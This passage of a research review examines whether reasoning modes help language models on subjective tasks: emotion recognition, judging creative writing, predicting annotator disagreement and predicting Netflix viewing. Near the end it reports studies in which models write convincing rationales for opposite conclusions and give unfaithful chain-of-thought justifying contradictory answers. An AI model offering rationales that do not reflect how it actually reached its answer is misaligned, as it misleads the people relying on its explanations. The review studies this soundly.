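The thinking-mode comparison is the better test because the model stays the same. Thinking did not hurt performance on simple sentiment when the prompt had no examples, and it improved emotion recognition for six of the seven models. Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral AI, gained the most, rising 16 points from a score of only 22 without thinking. The other six models gained 2.3 points on average.

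The 19.9-point loss on film reviews highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from one pair of models. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9. With examples, both scored 99.3. The other four reasoning models lost between 0.9 and 5.3 points. DeepSeek-R1 can clearly tell positive reviews from negative ones, since it scored 99.3 with examples, so its 78.0 may have more to do with how it responded to the prompt without them.

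Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to the number of classes. But the datasets also differ in subject and style, and people probably disagree more about whether a comment expresses annoyance or anger than about whether a reviewer liked a film. We can't tell from the study whether thinking helped because there were more options, because the options were more alike, or because the question was more subjective.

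In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) asked different questions about the same 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A model reads the original post and one reply, then predicts the belief, emotion and intent that the poster will express in response, choosing from four options for each. In another task, it predicts which of two replies changed the poster's mind. The researchers ran Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 at three sizes with thinking off and on, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

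| Question | 4B, off | 4B, on | 35B, off | 35B, on | 397B, off | 397B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25.3 | 25.0 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| Belief | 66.0 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 69.8 | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| Intent | 60.8 | 60.5 | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| More persuasive reply | 64.0 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Thinking helped the two larger models predict emotion but slightly hurt all three on belief. Out of 400 questions on each type of mental state, the largest model got 31 more right on emotion and six fewer on belief. The drop on belief is small, but it occurred at every model size, which makes it harder to dismiss. The 35B model got 29 fewer questions right on intent, a loss about as large as the best gain on emotion, and the researchers have no clear explanation for it.

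They suggest that people state beliefs openly but only hint at emotions, so a model has more to infer by thinking when the question is about emotion. That may be true of the original post, but the model has to identify the belief that the poster expresses later, in a response it never sees. The answer key is also indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct options after reading the poster's response, and three people checked a tenth of them.

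### Judging creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that subjective judgement needs reasoning. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of literary taste with 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones, in genres from poetry to advertising. Language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with serious errors of grammar or fact, so that a judge would have to choose on creativity, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This excludes the closest pairs, so the benchmark tests shared preferences more than individual taste.

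The paper compares two kinds of reward model. A *scalar* model reads a text and produces a number, while a *generative* model, as used here, writes out its reasoning before choosing. The paper tests three generative models in two languages, and the six results average 64.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Its headline result is 81.8% for generative models against 52.7% for scalar ones, but the 81.8% comes from one model in one language.

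| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

All three write out reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the 25-point gap in English between the two 7B models. Without the best model, the generative average is 58%, below the 62.6% that one scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored in English.

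The scalar results probably also contain a mistake. AceMath-7B, which Nvidia designed to score maths solutions, and a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth, functional documents such as CVs and reports, one scored 48.0% and the other 49.0%. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match that closely, so somebody probably copied a row by accident. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average only from 52.7% to 54.7%, but it removes the evidence of how at least one of the models performs in English.

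The paper emphasizes how widely each model's score varies between genres, but small samples make these comparisons less reliable. For example, AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly every score for that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs of poems and that the model got two right.

The pairs are also less well matched for length than the abstract implies. In English, the preferred text averages 1,450 words and the other 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that favours longer texts could therefore beat 50% without assessing quality. The paper doesn't report how well such a judge would do. In the forum discussions that Zamani and colleagues used, always choosing the longer reply picks the persuasive one 65.5% of the time, slightly more often than the average generative model picks the preferred text in creative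 writing.

General-purpose models judged writing poorly, averaging 53.9% accuracy, and those with thinking did no better than those without. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at high effort and Claude Opus 4 with thinking scored 61.0%, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% without thinking. Ying and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy. But they count DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, although both reason before they answer, and they don't compare any one model with its thinking on and off. Their results therefore show that a reasoning model can be a poor judge of fiction, but not whether it would be better or worse without the reasoning.

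Other studies have found that scalar reward models do better than generative ones on writing. In *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar model scored 67.7% on writing and a generative one 62.4%, possibly because long texts with varied formatting distracted the generative model. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports 64.7% for a scalar model and 57.5% for a generative one on a test of cultural and creative writing, though the generative model had much less training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which chain-of-thought lowered accuracy on creative writing, but cautions against concluding that thinking is unsuited to the task. A reward model's training seems to matter at least as much as whether it writes out its reasons.

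### Why reasoning might help in one case and hurt in another

Dong and colleagues explain this by arguing that models that learned to reason on proofs and code apply the same rigid style to questions about people. Their evidence is that Mistral-7B, which is weaker at maths, improved on every task, while Qwen2.5-7B had mixed results and the commercial models mostly got worse. The creative writing results also fit this explanation. The two weaker generative reward models were built on Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, while the best one was built on an ordinary Qwen model.

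Other results contradict it. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, which is strong at maths, gained over 20 points on irony and sarcasm, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker, lost 8 to 10. Magistral and the Qwen3 models also learned to reason largely on problems with checkable answers, and thinking improved their recognition of emotions. Dong and colleagues show that the persona a model adopts can change its score far more than any of their three prompts did, so style matters. But they didn't measure how mathematical the models' reasoning was, and a comparison of two small open models can't separate the effect of skill at maths from the effects of their other differences.

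If large models have fixed priors, as Chochlakis and colleagues argue, reasoning should rarely change their answers. GPT-5.2 fits this account when it reasons briefly, since its average scores moved by about a point at most on all five tasks that Guo and colleagues used. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 gained 10 points or more on sarcasm with long reasoning, which does not fit. Perhaps brief reasoning mostly justifies the answer a model would have given anyway, while longer reasoning gives it a chance to reach a different one. Fixed priors also can't explain why reasoning would make a judgement worse.

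The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps smaller models more than larger ones. Chochlakis and colleagues saw gains only in smaller models, and at Netflix the small open models gained more than the commercial one. But thinking helped Qwen-3.5 predict emotions only at the two larger sizes, and the smallest model that Huang and Wang tested, Granite 3.3-2B, lost 6 points on emotions and 10 on product reviews. Small models often start with low scores, which leaves them more to gain, but they may also be worse at keeping a long argument coherent, which would reduce the gain.

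Huang and Wang studied how reasoning leads to errors. When a film review was clearly positive, models often brought up a minor complaint, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally called the review negative as a result. The same attention to small details is useful for distinguishing annoyance from anger, because such details separate the two. Huang and Wang don't count how often these errors happened, and almost any error that follows long reasoning could be mistaken for overthinking.

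If this idea is right, the same reasoning can hurt on an easy task and help on a hard one, whether or not the task is subjective. Suppose reasoning corrects 40% of a model's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. A model that starts at 95% accuracy gains 2 percentage points and loses 4.75, so reasoning makes it worse. A model that starts at 60% gains 16 points and loses 3. At these rates, reasoning helps only if the starting accuracy is below about 89%.

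Many of the results fit the idea that reasoning helps most where a model has the most room to improve. With reasoning, the commercial model at Netflix scored lower on the two tasks where it already scored about 0.9. Film reviews gained little or nothing in any study, while emotions and sarcasm had the most room for improvement. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) likewise found thinking most useful on harder comparisons. But a low starting score isn't enough, because reasoning can only correct an error if the model has some idea of what the right answer would look like. Thinking lowered the smallest Qwen-3.5's score on belief from 66% and left its score on emotion at 25%, the same as guessing.

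Another explanation, from Chochlakis and colleagues, is that reasoning works best when people agree on the labels and can check them formally, which would account for its success in mathematics. The only direct evidence from subjective tasks suggests the opposite. Zamani and colleagues had three people answer 40 questions of each type with the poster's response in view. Cohen's kappa (like Fleiss' kappa, but for two people at a time) averaged 0.91 for belief, 0.71 for intent and 0.62 for emotion. Thinking helped with emotion, where people agreed least, and slightly hurt with belief, where they agreed most.

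Emotion was also the hardest question for the models, so thinking may have helped because people agreed less on the answers or because the models' starting scores were low. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need several ratings of every item. They could then choose items that are equally hard for a model and compare the effect of thinking on those that people agree on with its effect on those that they dispute.

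## Can reasoning models predict when people will disagree?

A gold label doesn't show how close the vote was, so a judge can predict every label correctly without knowing which items are disputed. A moderation team that can read only a few of the posts its model handles needs a prediction of how people would split on each post, so it can focus on the ones that divide them.

A language model judge can be certain, and right, that the majority will call a post hateful even if 40% of people would not, so its confidence does not measure how much people will disagree.

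Reasoning could plausibly help or hurt a model's predictions of when people will disagree. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the text a model writes before answering may contain reasons for each possible answer, which is roughly what it needs to predict disagreement. But RLVR rewards a model for settling on one answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) warns that this can lead the model to put most of its probability on a single output.

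### The test

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses five datasets. One contains posts from the social network Gab that people rated for hate speech, and another contains chatbot replies that people compared for helpfulness. The other three come from emotion ratings of Reddit comments, which the researchers turned into separate yes-or-no questions about whether a comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion. From each dataset, they drew 1,000 random items and a separate set of 200 disputed ones, on which at least two raters disagreed with the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

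The paper tested five pairs of models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each pair had a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which the paper calls an RLVR model, and an ordinary model built on the same base model. The ordinary model answered either directly or after chain-of-thought. Testing each pair on five datasets, with and without rated examples in the prompt, gave 50 paired comparisons.

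### Two ways to score a forecast

If a share p of raters says "yes", the variance of their answers is p(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Writing p̂ for the share the model predicts, the two measures are

variance correlation = Corr(p(1 − p), p̂(1 − p̂))

distributional alignment = average of |p − p̂|

Both metrics are calculated over all items in a set. A high *variance correlation* means that the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. Despite its name, *distributional alignment* measures a gap, so lower is better. Three posts are enough to show that the two metrics can rank judges differently.

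| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Variance correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters saying "hateful" | 30% | 40% | 50% | | |
| Judge E's forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Judge F's forecast | 50% | 40% | 40% | −0.97 | 0.10 |

Judge E's predictions are always 20 points too low, but they rank the posts correctly. Judge F is closer on average, but it predicts the most disagreement on post 1, which has the least. For a team with time to read only one post, judge E is the better choice. Variance correlation, however, doesn't measure whether a judge predicts the right majority. Shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance, so a judge that got every majority backwards could still score a perfect 1.

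Using only a few raters per item also makes any forecast look less accurate than it is. If 60% of all people would call a post hateful, the share among five random raters will differ from 60% by 17 points on average, so even a forecast of exactly 60% would appear to be off by that much.

### Disputed items

On the disputed sets, the RLVR models won 18% of the 50 comparisons. An RLVR model won if its gap was smaller than its counterpart's with both chain-of-thought and direct answers, so three equally good settings would each win about a third of the time. The paper's full results show that the RLVR models beat the counterpart's chain-of-thought forecasts in 11 of the 50 comparisons and its direct answers in about half. Chain-of-thought improved the counterparts' forecasts in 70% of the comparisons.

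The table shows the average gap across the five model sizes when the prompt contains no examples. The last column is DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human ratings. The first two rows follow the paper's model-by-model results because the large models' figures for those datasets are swapped in its summary table.

| Disputed items | Direct | Chain-of-thought | RLVR model | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
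|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.109 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.166 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.153 |

On four of the five datasets, the RLVR models did better than ordinary counterparts that answered directly but worse than those that used chain-of-thought. The harm is therefore relative to ordinary models using chain-of-thought. With examples in the prompt, the RLVR models looked worse. They had the largest average gap on four datasets, though by only 0.002 on chatbot preference.

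But a judge that always predicted 50% would beat all the large models' averages. The true share on a disputed item always lies between a third and two thirds, so this judge could never be off by more than 0.167. A low gap on these sets mainly shows that a model predicts close splits. The moderation team needs a model that can tell disputed posts from undisputed ones, and a low gap doesn't show that.

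### A normal mix of items

The random sets test that ability, and the RLVR models did rather well on them. These are the variance correlations, again averaged over model sizes and without examples.

| Random items | Direct | Chain-of-thought | RLVR model | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.374 | 0.554 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.020 |
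| Positive emotion | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.336 |
| Negative emotion | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.530 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.289 |

The RLVR models had the highest average of the three large-model settings on three datasets, and on four when the prompt included examples. They also had a smaller gap than both modes of the counterpart in 62% of comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, RLVR-style reasoning degrades disagreement modelling, but this describes only the results on the disputed sets. These results give a team choosing which posts to read from an ordinary stream no reason to avoid a reasoning model, although none of the large models predicted disagreement well.

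DeBERTa did best on four of the five datasets, after training on at most 2,000 items per task. Each item needed ratings from at least four people, which many projects don't have. On chatbot preference, it could barely identify which items were disputed (a correlation of 0.020), yet its gap on the disputed set was only 0.109, probably because it had learned to predict a nearly even split for every item.

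Larger models were not reliably better at predicting disagreement. Performance rose with model size in 87% of 30 settings when the task was to predict the majority label, but in only 57% when the task was to predict how labels split on disputed items.

Longer thinking didn't help much either. Ni and colleagues made models think for longer by replacing the marker that ends their thinking with the word "Wait", up to twice. Across 40 comparisons, this rarely improved the forecasts by a statistically significant amount. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 is perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, and scored 39.5 with a thinking budget of 4,000 tokens.

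### Asking for a percentage

A researcher can ask a model what share of raters it expects to say "yes", or sample several answers from the model and count them. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 settings, using ten sampled answers. Asking for the share gave a higher variance correlation in 95% of settings and a smaller gap on disputed items in 98%, but it predicted the majority label better in only 28%.

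The comparison was unfair to sampling, though, because the model was prompted to predict the label most raters would choose. If raters split 60 to 40, a perfect judge would give the majority label all ten times, which would look like a 100 to 0 split. As with majority voting in the Netflix study, repeated sampling reveals a model's usual answer.

Other studies still generally find that models come closer to people's answers when they state the distribution than when their answers are sampled. *CogGym* (2026) found this in the vast majority of experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same for most general-purpose models, but the reverse for models trained on records of human behaviour. One of those, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it had to state the distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes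 the advantage of stated distributions as a gap between knowledge and simulation, meaning that a model may be able to describe how opinion divides without reproducing that division in its own answers.

Averaging several stated forecasts also helps. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, collected ten forecasts per item from Qwen3-32B, and averaging them cut the error on irony from 0.26 to 0.24. They also tried a technique from mathematics, in which a second model marks each step of the reasoning and the attempt with the best marks is selected. This left the error at 0.26, although always picking the best of the ten forecasts would have cut it to 0.11. The second model evidently couldn't recognise a good forecast from the reasoning behind it.

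### Is RLVR to blame?

Four of the five "RLVR models" are distillations of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that it did this instead of running reinforcement learning on the smaller models. Only R1 itself, the 671B model, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On disputed items, R1 had a smaller gap than its counterpart with chain-of-thought in six of ten comparisons, while the four distilled models had a smaller gap in about five of 40. The poor results therefore come mostly from models that learned to imitate R1's reasoning. The 8B comparison is also harder to interpret because the counterpart belongs to the Tulu 3 family, whose developers did use RLVR in its training.

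The prompts also differed. All of them contained general advice about disagreement, but the counterparts' chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to focus on how clear or ambiguous the post was. The RLVR models did not receive this instruction, which may account for some of the counterparts' advantage.

Ni and colleagues offer another explanation, based on reading the reasoning of R1 and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on 40 posts. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning treated every rater as applying the guideline in the same way, while V3's considered readers with different backgrounds. For example, R1 did not count "the left" as a protected group, so it predicted that raters would agree that an attack on the left was not hate speech. V3 predicted that people on the left might take offence. The researchers suggest that training on maths and code led R1 to look for the objective part of a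 prompt.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but 40 posts from one pair of models can't establish it, particularly as the researchers picked the posts on which the two models' forecasts differed most. The reasoning model also did comparatively well in this pair. V3 predicted a more even split than the reasoning model in 87.5% of the cases, which would help it on disputed posts whether or not it captured the raters' views. Some of V3's predictions of disagreement were also wrong. The ordinary models gave higher hate scores to posts with capital letters or exclamation marks. No rater called the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful, but an ordinary model using chain-of-thought predicted that 60% would, while its R1 counterpart predicted 30%.

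A later experiment separates the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model reading it. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on items with 100 raters each. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. Reasoning brought their answer probabilities closer to the human split in 19 of 21 cases. The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by another. On one of the three datasets, the text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how far the probabilities were from people's, while the choice of model explained 83%. Reasoning seems to determine which answer a model ranks first, while the model's existing tendencies largely determine how much probability the other answers get. The measured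 benefit of reasoning may be too large, however, because the baseline scores came from forcing reasoning models to answer at once, which they were not trained to do.

None of this repeats the full comparison on newer models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the most similar data, 2,000 Reddit comments of the same kind, but doesn't compare the models with and without reasoning. The spread of GPT-5.4 mini's sampled answers correlated at 0.23 with the spread of human ratings, and Claude Haiku 4.5's at 0.20. A small fine-tuned model reached 0.47, though it may have seen some of the comments in training.

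### Training on the split

Training can reward honest forecasts. Suppose a model states a probability q that a rater will say "yes", and training then picks one rater at random. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the rater says "yes" and q² if not. When a share p says "yes", the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. On a 60 to 40 item, saying 60% costs 0.24 on average and saying 100% costs 0.40. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes the use of this penalty, the *Brier score*, to train a model's confidence in its answers. The labels have to come from individual raters, because against a majority label the best forecast for the same item would be 100%.

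In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for matching the recorded split and for giving a rationale that mentioned why people might disagree. The table shows the average gap for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Majority labels | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
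| Majority labels, then a reward for accuracy | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Labels, rationales and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full method, with rewards for split and rationale | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

Most of the improvement over majority labels came from examples that reflected how divided the raters were, and the new rewards added a little more. Accuracy did not fall. The third row also gives some evidence on whether correctness rewards make forecasts worse, since it compares one model before and after training with such a reward. The gap hardly changed, and with Llama 3.1 8B it shrank on two tasks and grew on one. But the training was brief and rewarded subjective labels, so this result can't rule out damage from long training on mathematics.

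### Choosing what people should read

A team without repeated ratings can look for disagreement among models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide people. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, got a similar signal from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, by prompting it to judge each post from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. They checked whether the five decisions matched and whether the written justifications were similar.

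On 1,000 posts rated for hate speech, the combined signal had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, compared with 0.34 for the split in the five votes alone and 0.26 for a single judge's stated confidence. Differences between the justifications alone had a correlation of 0.38, which is within the combined signal's margin of error, so including the votes may add little. Given one post from the most disputed quarter and one from the rest, the combined signal ranks the disputed post higher 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A team relying on it would find more disputes than by reading posts at random, but would still miss many.

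## Why can a model argue for opposite predictions about the same user?

A streaming service that wants to predict whether a viewer will play something from a row of films has only that viewer's history to go on, and the same history can support good arguments for both "yes" and "no". A moderation team, by contrast, can collect more ratings of a disputed post.

### Testing recommendations on old data

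*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test a recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees. A company can show new recommendations to some of its users and watch what they do, but few academics have the access to do this. Researchers can recruit volunteers to try the system, though usually not many. They can also test it *offline* by comparing its picks with a log of what people did. Most research uses offline tests because they are cheap and repeatable.

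The log covers only what users did with the titles they came across. Suppose a new system recommends a film that a viewer would love but has never seen listed. The system gets no credit because the film isn't in the log, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out. If the evaluator treats missing titles as dislikes, the recommendation counts as a mistake.

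Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how much this matters. They ranked 97 versions of film recommenders twice, once on ordinary logs of film ratings and once on 51 people's reports of how much they wanted to watch each film in a large pool. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the task was to pick ten films that people were very interested in, the best set-up using the logs reached a tau of 0.29, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Two of the recommenders that did best with the 51 people never ranked higher than 22nd on the logs.

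Even a complete log would record only what people do, which can differ from what they want. For example, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people may reply to a post because it made them angry. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can steadily raise engagement until its users suddenly quit, and the log would show no sign of a problem before then.

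### How scrolling becomes a label

When a viewer plays something from the fourth row of the Netflix homepage, Ziabari and colleagues label the three rows above it as skips because they assume the viewer saw them. They leave the lower rows unlabeled because the viewer may never have reached them.

Eye-tracking supports the assumption that people see the rows they pass. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films from an imitation Netflix page with ten rows and five films visible in each. By the time someone clicked on a film, they had almost always looked at the visible films in every row above it. *Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings and found that, for most rows, people skipped a neighbouring row about once for every ten times they moved to it.

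But a user can see a row and pass it without disliking it. In Kang's data, participants clicked on 3.3% of the films they looked at in the top row and 2.1% of those they looked at in the sixth, even though the rows were in random order. Some skips therefore reflect where a row was on the page.

The rule also misses some of the clearest failures. Someone who scrolls through the whole page and leaves without playing anything produces no skips, because a skip requires a play further down. For the same reason, the last row on a page can only be a "play". Since Netflix fills the page with rows it expects the viewer to like, the viewer might easily have chosen many of the rows they skipped.

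### Two arguments about one viewer

Ziabari and colleagues took a balanced set of plays and skips. For each one, they gave a capable language model the viewer's history, the context of the session and the titles in the row. They then asked it for two rationales, one for why the viewer would play something from the row and one for why the viewer would skip the row. Only one rationale could match what the viewer did.

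Ziabari and colleagues began with 1,246 pairs of rationales. They discarded any pair in which either rationale misdescribed a title, invented an event in the viewer's history or gave the viewer a trait that the history didn't support. This left 960 pairs, or 77%. They use the term *bidirectional rationalisation* for the model's ability to build a coherent, factually accurate case for opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Fact-checking can't settle which conclusion is right, because the facts in both rationales are correct.

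Of the 960 pairs, 916 fit at least one of four trade-offs that designers of recommender systems have long known about. The table paraphrases the paper's example of each trade-off.

| Trade-off | Case for "play" | Case for "skip" | The viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent or long-term taste | Has lately watched light-hearted, inspiring titles | Has long preferred intense, emotional drama | Skipped |
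| Whole taste or one facet | Likes fantasy, drama and romance, and watched 96% of one title | Likes action and thrillers, and these titles are too dark | Played |
| Popular or niche | Likes animation from popular franchises | Wants a kind of humour and adventure that this gentle title lacks | Skipped |
| New or familiar | Likes comedy but has also tried documentaries and thrillers | Tends to skip films that are long, intense or dark | Played |

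In the first example, the row contained films with a romantic or comic tone. The argument for "play" is that the viewer recently watched light-hearted titles and will like more of the same. The argument for "skip" is that the viewer's longer history is full of romance and drama with a strong emotional tone, so these films will seem too slight. Both arguments describe the history accurately but give the recent titles different weight, and the history alone doesn't show which weighting is correct. The viewer skipped the row, so the argument for "skip" was right this time, but another viewer with the same history might have been in the mood for a comedy.

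The four trade-offs explain less than readers might infer from the figure of 916. Almost any two opposing arguments about a viewing history will differ in their emphasis on older or newer titles, or on one genre or several, so most pairs would fit at least one of the trade-offs. The paper doesn't report how often two people sorting the pairs would agree. Knowing the trade-off also doesn't help predict which side will win.

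Some of the surviving arguments are also weak, because the filter removed false statements but could miss bad logic. In the second example, the argument for "skip" is that the viewer likes thrillers, yet the recommended thrillers won't appeal to them.

The researchers told the model which conclusion to defend each time. The 77% therefore measures what the model can justify on request, not how often it would change its own prediction. A good film critic could also defend either conclusion, and a model that couldn't would probably understand viewers less well. The finding matters because if a model can write a convincing rationale for whichever outcome it is given, a convincing rationale is no evidence that the prediction is correct.

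Models sometimes justify contradictory answers without being told to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. By a strict definition, such contradictions affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, so they are rare in the better models, at least on questions with a factual answer.

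### Does the prediction change as well?

Ziabari and colleagues don't report how often a model contradicts itself about the same row, but their comparison of prompts gives a partial answer. They tried ten prompt formats on Llama 3.1 8B before training it. Changes in macro-F1 are percentages of the simple prompt's score, so a change of +10% would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.55. The last column is calculated from the paper's ratios of "play" to "skip" predictions.

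| Format | What the prompt asked for | Change in macro-F1 | Rows predicted "play" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Will the viewer play something? Yes or no | – | 75% |
| Simple, reversed | Will the viewer skip the row? Yes or no | −26.79% | 95% |
| Reason | A brief analysis, then "play" or "skip" | +4.21% | 44% |
| Reason, reversed | The same, but asking about a skip | −7.39% | 25% |
| Pros and cons | Signals for each side, then a decision | +0.76% | 47% |
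| Pattern | Genre, progress and rewatching | −12.33% | 84% |
| Timing | Recent activity and time of viewing | −13.75% | 88% |
| Persona | A viewer type, such as "binge watcher" | −18.40% | 85% |
| Evidence | Specific cues and a probability | −25.89% | 96% |
| Habit | Patterns over time, with several scores | −28.83% | 97% |

Depending on the format, the model predicted that viewers would play between 25% and 97% of rows. If the researchers ran every format on the same rows, its predictions must have differed between the two most extreme formats for at least 72% of them, and just asking for a brief analysis before the answer must have changed at least 31%. This is more direct evidence of unstable predictions than the paired rationales are, although it comes from a much weaker model.

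Plain reasoning gave the best result, while the more elaborate formats mostly made the model predict "play" for nearly everything. With the habit format, it predicted "play" 34 times as often as "skip". The evidence format told the model to answer "yes" only if the chance of a play was at least 80%, but it answered "yes" for 96% of rows. These formats asked a small model to fill in many fields at once, so a larger model might have done better.

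The pros and cons format made the model list the signals for both sides before deciding. This almost removed the bias towards "play" but raised the score by less than 1%. Listing both arguments evidently didn't help the model choose between them.

The paper gives no absolute scores, but its figures put limits on them. On a balanced set of 1,000 rows, the habit format would predict about 972 plays and 28 skips. Even if all 28 skips were right, its macro-F1 would be only 0.39. The habit format scored 28.83% below the simple prompt, so the simple prompt scored at most about 0.55, or about 0.50 if the 28 skips were no better than guesses. Plain reasoning scored 4.21% above the simple prompt, which puts it between about 0.52 and 0.58. That is still poor, since tossing a coin would score 0.50.

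### The same model in different roles

How often a model takes a side also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions people disagree on, including 100 matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and tested five models on them in several roles. As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of itself, and either compared the two or scored them separately. In the debate role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on the questions of taste, counting ties and equal scores as neutral.

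| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Scoring them separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22% | 19% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% | 6% | 34% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 1% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 27% | 39% | 66% |

A company that checked only a model's direct answers would think the model was impartial, and might then use it as a judge even though it almost always picks one side in that role. Another model trained on those judgements could learn the same bias.

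But a judge can choose the better of two arguments without taking a stance. The prompt told judges to consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and someone with no opinion about live music can still find one essay better written. When the researchers replaced the essays with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral as a judge, which suggests that much of its preference came from the writing. The judge's own tendencies also matter, because how often a model declared a tie hardly depended on which models had argued.

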